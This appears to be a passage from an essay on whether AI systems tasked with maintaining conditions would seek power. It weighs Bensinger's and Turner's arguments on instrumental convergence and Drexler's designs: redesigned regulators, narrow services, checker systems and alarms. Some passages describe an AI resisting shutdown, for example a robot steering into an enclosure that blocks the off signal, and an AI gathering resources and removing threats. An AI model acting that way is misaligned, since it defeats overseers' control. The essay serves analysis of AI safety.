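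The Ethiopian crew disconnected MCAS after two activations by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* describes. This interrupted MCAS but left them only a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabiliser. MCAS activated four times in total, so they seem to have switched the motor back on. Turning off a regulator doesn't undo what it has already done, and may also disable the tool people need to repair the damage. In its review, the FAA therefore required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

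Predictability makes people safer only if the people at the controls know the rule. MCAS followed a simple rule, and Boeing's engineers had discussed both the single sensor and the repeated pushes before the aeroplane entered service. But the FAA agreed in March 2016 to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and many pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash. The second crash happened four months after Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the aeroplane, as the NTSB points out.

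### Expansion by copying

Bacteria, cancers and computer worms can take over resources on a large scale without any planning. If a bacterium and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, there would be nearly 5 billion trillion of them after a day, though they would run out of food long before that. Bacteria that take in more sugar tend to leave more copies, so the trait spreads without any bacterium working out that more sugar would be useful.

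Copying can also produce something like resistance to shutdown. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but ten of a billion bacteria, and those ten survive because of a heritable mutation. If they divide every 20 minutes, there will be a billion again in about nine hours, and the same drug will no longer work. Cancer cells evolve in a similar way. Mutations allow some cells to ignore the body's signals to stop dividing, and treatment can leave behind the cells it harms least. A growing tumour may also cause new blood vessels to form, which bring it more oxygen and sugar. It can eventually kill the body it depends on, which a planner trying to keep the tumour alive would avoid.

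A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses, and it spread quickly because it could try so many. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It used so much network capacity that it disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

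A worm can be harder to stop if its author planned ahead. Robert Morris's 1988 worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it went ahead anyway. Morris added this rule so that administrators couldn't keep the worm out by making their machines falsely report that they were already infected. The worm only followed the rule, much as a thermostat uses a backup battery that its designer provided.

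All these cases show that a system can be dangerous without looking ahead. Copying also weakens the limits that contain an ordinary regulator. A single bacterium has almost no power, but the population's power grows with every division. Destroying one copy of a computer worm leaves the others running. When copies can mutate, the behavior of the first is no longer enough to predict the behavior of the rest. A heating program that could install itself on other computers could gain power and survive the destruction of any one copy, even if it never looked ahead.

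## Whether simple regulators can do demanding upkeep

Someone who believes that upkeep leads to power-seeking can accept that thermostats are harmless and put this down to their easy job. A room gets too warm or too cold, and the remedy is always less heat or more. The upkeep that people would want from advanced AI, such as defending a computer network or keeping a pandemic out of a country, may need lookahead, a broad view of the threats and a broad range of actions, all of which a thermostat lacks. If so, the thermostat's safety doesn't show that more demanding upkeep would be safe.

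### New threats and fatal errors

There are two grounds for the objection that simple regulators can't do demanding upkeep. Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator with few responses can't counter many kinds of disturbance. Feedback also needs an error to respond to, so a thermostat reacts only after the room has cooled. Ashby explains that this kind of regulation can't be perfect, because the better the regulator holds the temperature steady, the less information it receives about what is disturbing it.

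Feedback still works well when small errors are survivable. Ashby's example is a land animal, which passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst and can use the early ones as signals to drink. An epidemic leaves less time for correction. If cases double every three days and officials notice the outbreak at 10 cases, there will be 1,280 by the time they respond three weeks later. In a computer network, the first successful intruder may copy every file before anyone corrects the error.

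However, a regulator can act before an error occurs without predicting it. A mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches reacts, as Ashby puts it, to the threat rather than to the disaster. The mouse needs only a fixed link between a warning and a response, as does the cow that responds to cold air before its blood cools.

So when the first error would be fatal, a regulator needs early warning, which is a weaker requirement than lookahead. But someone, or natural selection, must already have linked the right warning to the right response. If a threat is both new and fatal the first time, the regulator has no stored response and can't learn one by failing. The objection is strongest in these cases, which cover fewer jobs than "demanding upkeep" suggests.

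### Danger in the plan itself

Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gives a more radical version, in which the kind of system doing the work hardly matters. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. Suppose we know only that the plan would succeed at something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

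He gives three reasons:

- A plan that can do something so hard usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
- The plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats.
- People are both. Our bodies and food are made of usable matter, and we could build a rival system with a different plan.

Bensinger says the danger is "in the task itself". Saying that a regulator doesn't plan doesn't answer him, because his argument also covers written plans, which do no planning themselves. A fixed set of rules for keeping out every pandemic would be a plan in his sense, even if a very simple machine carried it out.

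Bensinger's argument applies only to goals that are hard enough to reach, as his own weighting of plans shows. The rule "heat the room when it is below 20 °C" is very short. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, this rule has far more weight than any particular plan that also involves seizing the local power station. For an easy job, a random successful plan would probably look much like a thermostat.

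Alex Turner, who led the work on power and shutdown that Thorstad criticises, replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that the world determines which plans are possible and what each would require, but not which one the system picks. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, search methods and safety filters.

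Turner compares choosing the plan most likely to succeed with choosing the safe plan most likely to succeed. The difference between the two plans' chances of success is the alignment tax. If the tax is zero, any danger comes entirely from how the system chooses. If no safe plan exists, the danger comes from the task itself, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever. Most tasks fall between these two extremes.

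If using only safe plans makes a system slightly less reliable each year, the loss grows when a condition must be maintained for a long time. Suppose the best plan for keeping out a disease is unsafe and works with probability 99.9 per cent each year, while the best safe plan works with probability 99 per cent. The difference is less than one percentage point over a single year, but over a century the chances of unbroken success are about 90 per cent and 37 per cent. A system designed only to maximise success therefore has much more to gain from the unsafe plan when the job is long, although a system that considers only safe plans still won't pick it.

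Turner adds that drawing plans at random with a preference for short ones is itself a way of choosing, so Bensinger has made an assumption about psychology after all. A commenter on Turner's essay replies with the example of two gas containers joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly find gas on both sides, because nearly every arrangement of the particles has gas on both sides. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door fast enough to trap them on one side, but the rarity of such arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person would fail to do so. The commenter claims only that Turner hasn't shown that AI is unlike the gas.

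Turner seems right about the logic, but the gas example shows how little it settles. The important question is whether the systems people build choose plans in a way that resembles a random draw. Bensinger says their plans will be more like random draws than like the plans of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. Participants in the discussion of his essay disagree about this, and one points out that training favours simple networks, which need not produce the shortest plans. Because the disagreement is about training, arguments about the space of all plans can't resolve it.

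Turner's reply also suggests that if the danger depends on how someone picks a plan, people may be able to avoid it by picking the plan themselves before the regulator runs.

### Designing the regulator and leaving it alone

A thermostat relies on intelligence that people applied once, when they designed it. The same arrangement can work for harder jobs if people or AI systems redesign the regulator from time to time and install each new version only after checking it.

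The seasonal influenza virus, for example, keeps changing, so no fixed vaccine works for long. Twice a year, experts convened by the World Health Organization review the strains in circulation and recommend which ones the next vaccines should target. People in meetings and laboratories, rather than the vaccine, do all the forecasting, and they can stop, argue or change their minds.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a similar separation for advanced AI. A system that translates documents doesn't need to contain the machinery that developed it, and developers can test a stable product extensively before they release it. Each redesign also has an achievement goal, such as "deliver a tested controller by March", so the designers do a series of finite jobs instead of the regulator doing an endless one. Finite jobs can still go wrong, as the enchanted broom shows, but these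 jobs produce a design that someone can inspect.

The drawback is delay, because manufacturers need about six months to produce an influenza vaccine and the virus keeps changing in the meantime. In the winter of 2014–15, most viruses of the main strain in the United States had drifted away from the one in the vaccine, and the vaccine cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by only about a fifth. People could tolerate this because influenza comes back every year and most patients recover.

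Drexler describes how a group of machines can learn from errors that are too serious for any one machine to make often. Suppose that *N* machines do similar work, and that developers promptly correct the cause of each new error after one machine encounters it. The chance that a given machine is the one to encounter it is at most 1/*N*, or one in 10,000 for a fleet of 10,000 cars. The burden of asking people for advice about each new situation falls in the same way, because one answer serves the whole fleet.

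But this helps only when the errors come one at a time. A worm like Slammer spreads before anyone has corrected anything. For a pandemic, *N* is 1, because there is only one world population to learn from.

The difficulty is deeper if an AI system does the designing, because that system has to look ahead and understand many threats. The planning then still happens, but in the designer instead of the regulator. The design is also a plan in Bensinger's sense, and if it runs to millions of lines, the people who approve it may not know what they are approving. Boeing's engineers approved MCAS despite its flaws, even though it was far simpler than that.

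Separating the designer from the regulator is still useful, because the designer doesn't need control of the plant and can be shut down between designs. People can also ask several designers for competing versions and have them criticise each other's work. These benefits depend on how quickly the threat changes. If attackers change their methods every hour, there will be pressure to redesign every hour, and approval will become a formality. A planner that can replace the regulator's rules at any time controls the plant, even without formal authority over it.

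### Many narrow regulators

A second possibility is to divide the condition into parts and give each part to a device that can do little else. Electricity grids have long worked this way. The frequency of Britain's grid has to stay close to 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), and it falls whenever people draw more power than the generators supply. Governors at power stations, descendants of Watt's, respond by increasing the power. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect some customers to save the rest. None of these devices needs a world model, and together they protect the electricity that hospitals, trains and water supplies depend on.

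Drexler argues that even very broad AI capabilities could take this form. He expects practical tasks to be naturally bounded in scope and duration, including choosing, monitoring and upgrading the narrower systems and supplying them with resources. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* later applies the same view to large language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

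*Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* gives everyday examples of simple safeguards in software. Trading firms put simple hard-coded checks between a trading program and the market. Other programs shut themselves down if they haven't received a signal from a central computer for a few seconds. The essay suggests a similar check for a robot. One AI system proposes actions, and a second, trained to reject anything that would disable the off switch, decides whether the robot carries them out. The first system might have goals that favour staying on, but it couldn't act on them without the second system's approval.

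The design would need an estimated two times as much computation, and critics in the discussion point to further drawbacks. The checker has to predict where a sequence of actions will lead, so it may need as good a model of the world as the proposer. For example, a robot might steer itself into a metal enclosure that blocks the shutdown signal, even though the switch still appears intact. A robot whose preferred plans keep getting rejected may also do its job badly. The author replies that even a checker less capable than a person would be useful, because it could examine every action in real time. That seems right for crude dangers but doubtful for subtle ones.

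Gaps between the parts are a problem even when no part is intelligent. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and the disturbance led a large wind farm and a gas power station to lose output. Protective devices also disconnected many small generators, as they were set to do after such a disturbance. The combined loss was larger than the reserve that the grid's operators were holding. When the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays cut off about a million customers. The grid survived, and most of those customers had power again within the hour. However, some trains had shut down when the frequency dropped and couldn't restart until a technician arrived.

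That was a success for narrow regulation, since the alternative was a much larger blackout. But no governor or relay could have detected beforehand that the settings worked badly together. People had to find that out, mostly after the event.

An intruder makes gaps more dangerous because, unlike the weather, he can look for them. Suppose a network has three checks and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten does. An attacker who can test the checks will look for a trick that fools all of them, such as logging in with a stolen password and then behaving like its owner.

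A coordinator that watches all the parts and handles any problem none of them covers would have a task close to "protect the network whatever happens", which is the open-ended job that the division was meant to avoid. Drexler thinks coordination can itself be split into bounded tasks, but he warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour and says that how to avoid this needs more study. Economic pressure also works against dividing the work, because since 2019 developers have found it convenient to train one general model and use it for many services.

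### An alarm at the limit

The least ambitious solution is to let a regulator fail, provided that it alerts someone. A thermostat, for example, could sound an alarm when the room falls below 18 °C. The alarm would cost almost nothing and wouldn't give the thermostat any ability to predict.

Suppose the boiler in the worked example breaks down on a night when it is −10 °C outside. The alarm goes off about a quarter of an hour after the thermostat calls for heat, and the room takes roughly another five hours to reach freezing point, so someone has time to find a fan heater or drain the pipes. If the boiler is working but too weak for the weather, the alarm goes off after about two hours. In both cases the thermostat doesn't need to identify the fault, because the person who answers the alarm can.

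An alarm depends on the same kind of sensor as the regulator, so it won't help if a lamp is warming the thermostat's strip, though a separate sensor would. The harder problem is that people may have too little time to respond when a regulator hands over control. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and left the pilots to fly the aeroplane. The readings confused them, and they raised the nose until the wings stalled. The aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

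The autopilot detected that it had reached its limits and handed over to the pilots, as this answer requires of a regulator. But the handover came at the worst moment, and because the automation was reliable, the pilots had had little practice at flying by hand at that height. An aeroplane in flight has no safe fallback like turning the heating off and putting on a coat. A train can usually stop, so a signalling system that fails can turn every signal red until people intervene. When a condition has a safe fallback, a fixed rule can maintain it while people decide what to do.

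Drexler argues that speed is often critical for tactical actions, while quality matters more in strategic planning, so people can still choose the strategy without slowing the immediate response. For example, a simple rule could disconnect a suspicious computer from a network at once, and people could then decide whether to shut down the whole office.

People can also get too many alarms. Suppose a network produces a million events a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. A team of ten people working eight-hour shifts would have less than five minutes for each of the 1,000 false alarms. The manager will be tempted to let an AI system dismiss the obvious false alarms. After a few quiet months, the manager might also let it lock accounts, and later change the firewall's rules or search for intruders on its own initiative. Each step saves work and looks reasonable, but together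 they turn an alarm into a planner that can take open-ended actions.

In the cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, the learned system only recommended set points, which is a more cautious way to combine a capable system with simple loops. A language model could do the same, reading alarms and suggesting settings within fixed limits. Those limits would have to hold even if the model had a good argument for crossing them, and after the hack of Hugging Face, nobody should rely on an instruction to keep the model within them.

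### Which upkeep needs a planner

Whether a job needs a planning regulator depends mainly on how well people know the threats in advance, whether small errors are survivable, and how much time people have to respond. The job's size and importance matter less.

| Upkeep | Threats | Time for people to act | What can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm room | known | hours | a thermostat with an alarm |
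| A steady grid frequency | mostly known | none at first, then minutes | fast narrow regulators, with people setting the reserves |
| Protection against seasonal influenza | a known kind that keeps changing | months | a vaccine that people redesign |
| A network free of common malware | known once somebody has met them | hours or days | fixed filters with frequent updates |
| A network safe from a skilled intruder | partly new, and adaptive | sometimes minutes | filters for the first response, and a planner, human or artificial |
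| A country free of a new pandemic | new | days or weeks, if someone notices early | people who plan, perhaps with AI advice |
| Any of these guaranteed for ever, whatever happens | open-ended | unknown | nothing that anyone could verify |

The first four jobs are demanding, and simple regulators already do much of the work. The objection from difficulty therefore goes too far if it says that all important upkeep needs a planner. It does hold for the intruder and the new pandemic, where somebody has to predict what a novel threat will do next. People can make those predictions themselves as long as they are fast enough. If attacks begin to unfold in seconds, it will become much harder to argue against giving an AI system both the foresight and the controls.

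People also have some choice about which row they are in. The condition "No infected traveller ever enters the country" fails at the first error, so it gives reason for almost any precaution. "No outbreak grows past a hundred cases" permits small errors, which health officials can respond to, as Ashby's animal responds to thirst, with testing, isolation and a published threshold for calling in more help.
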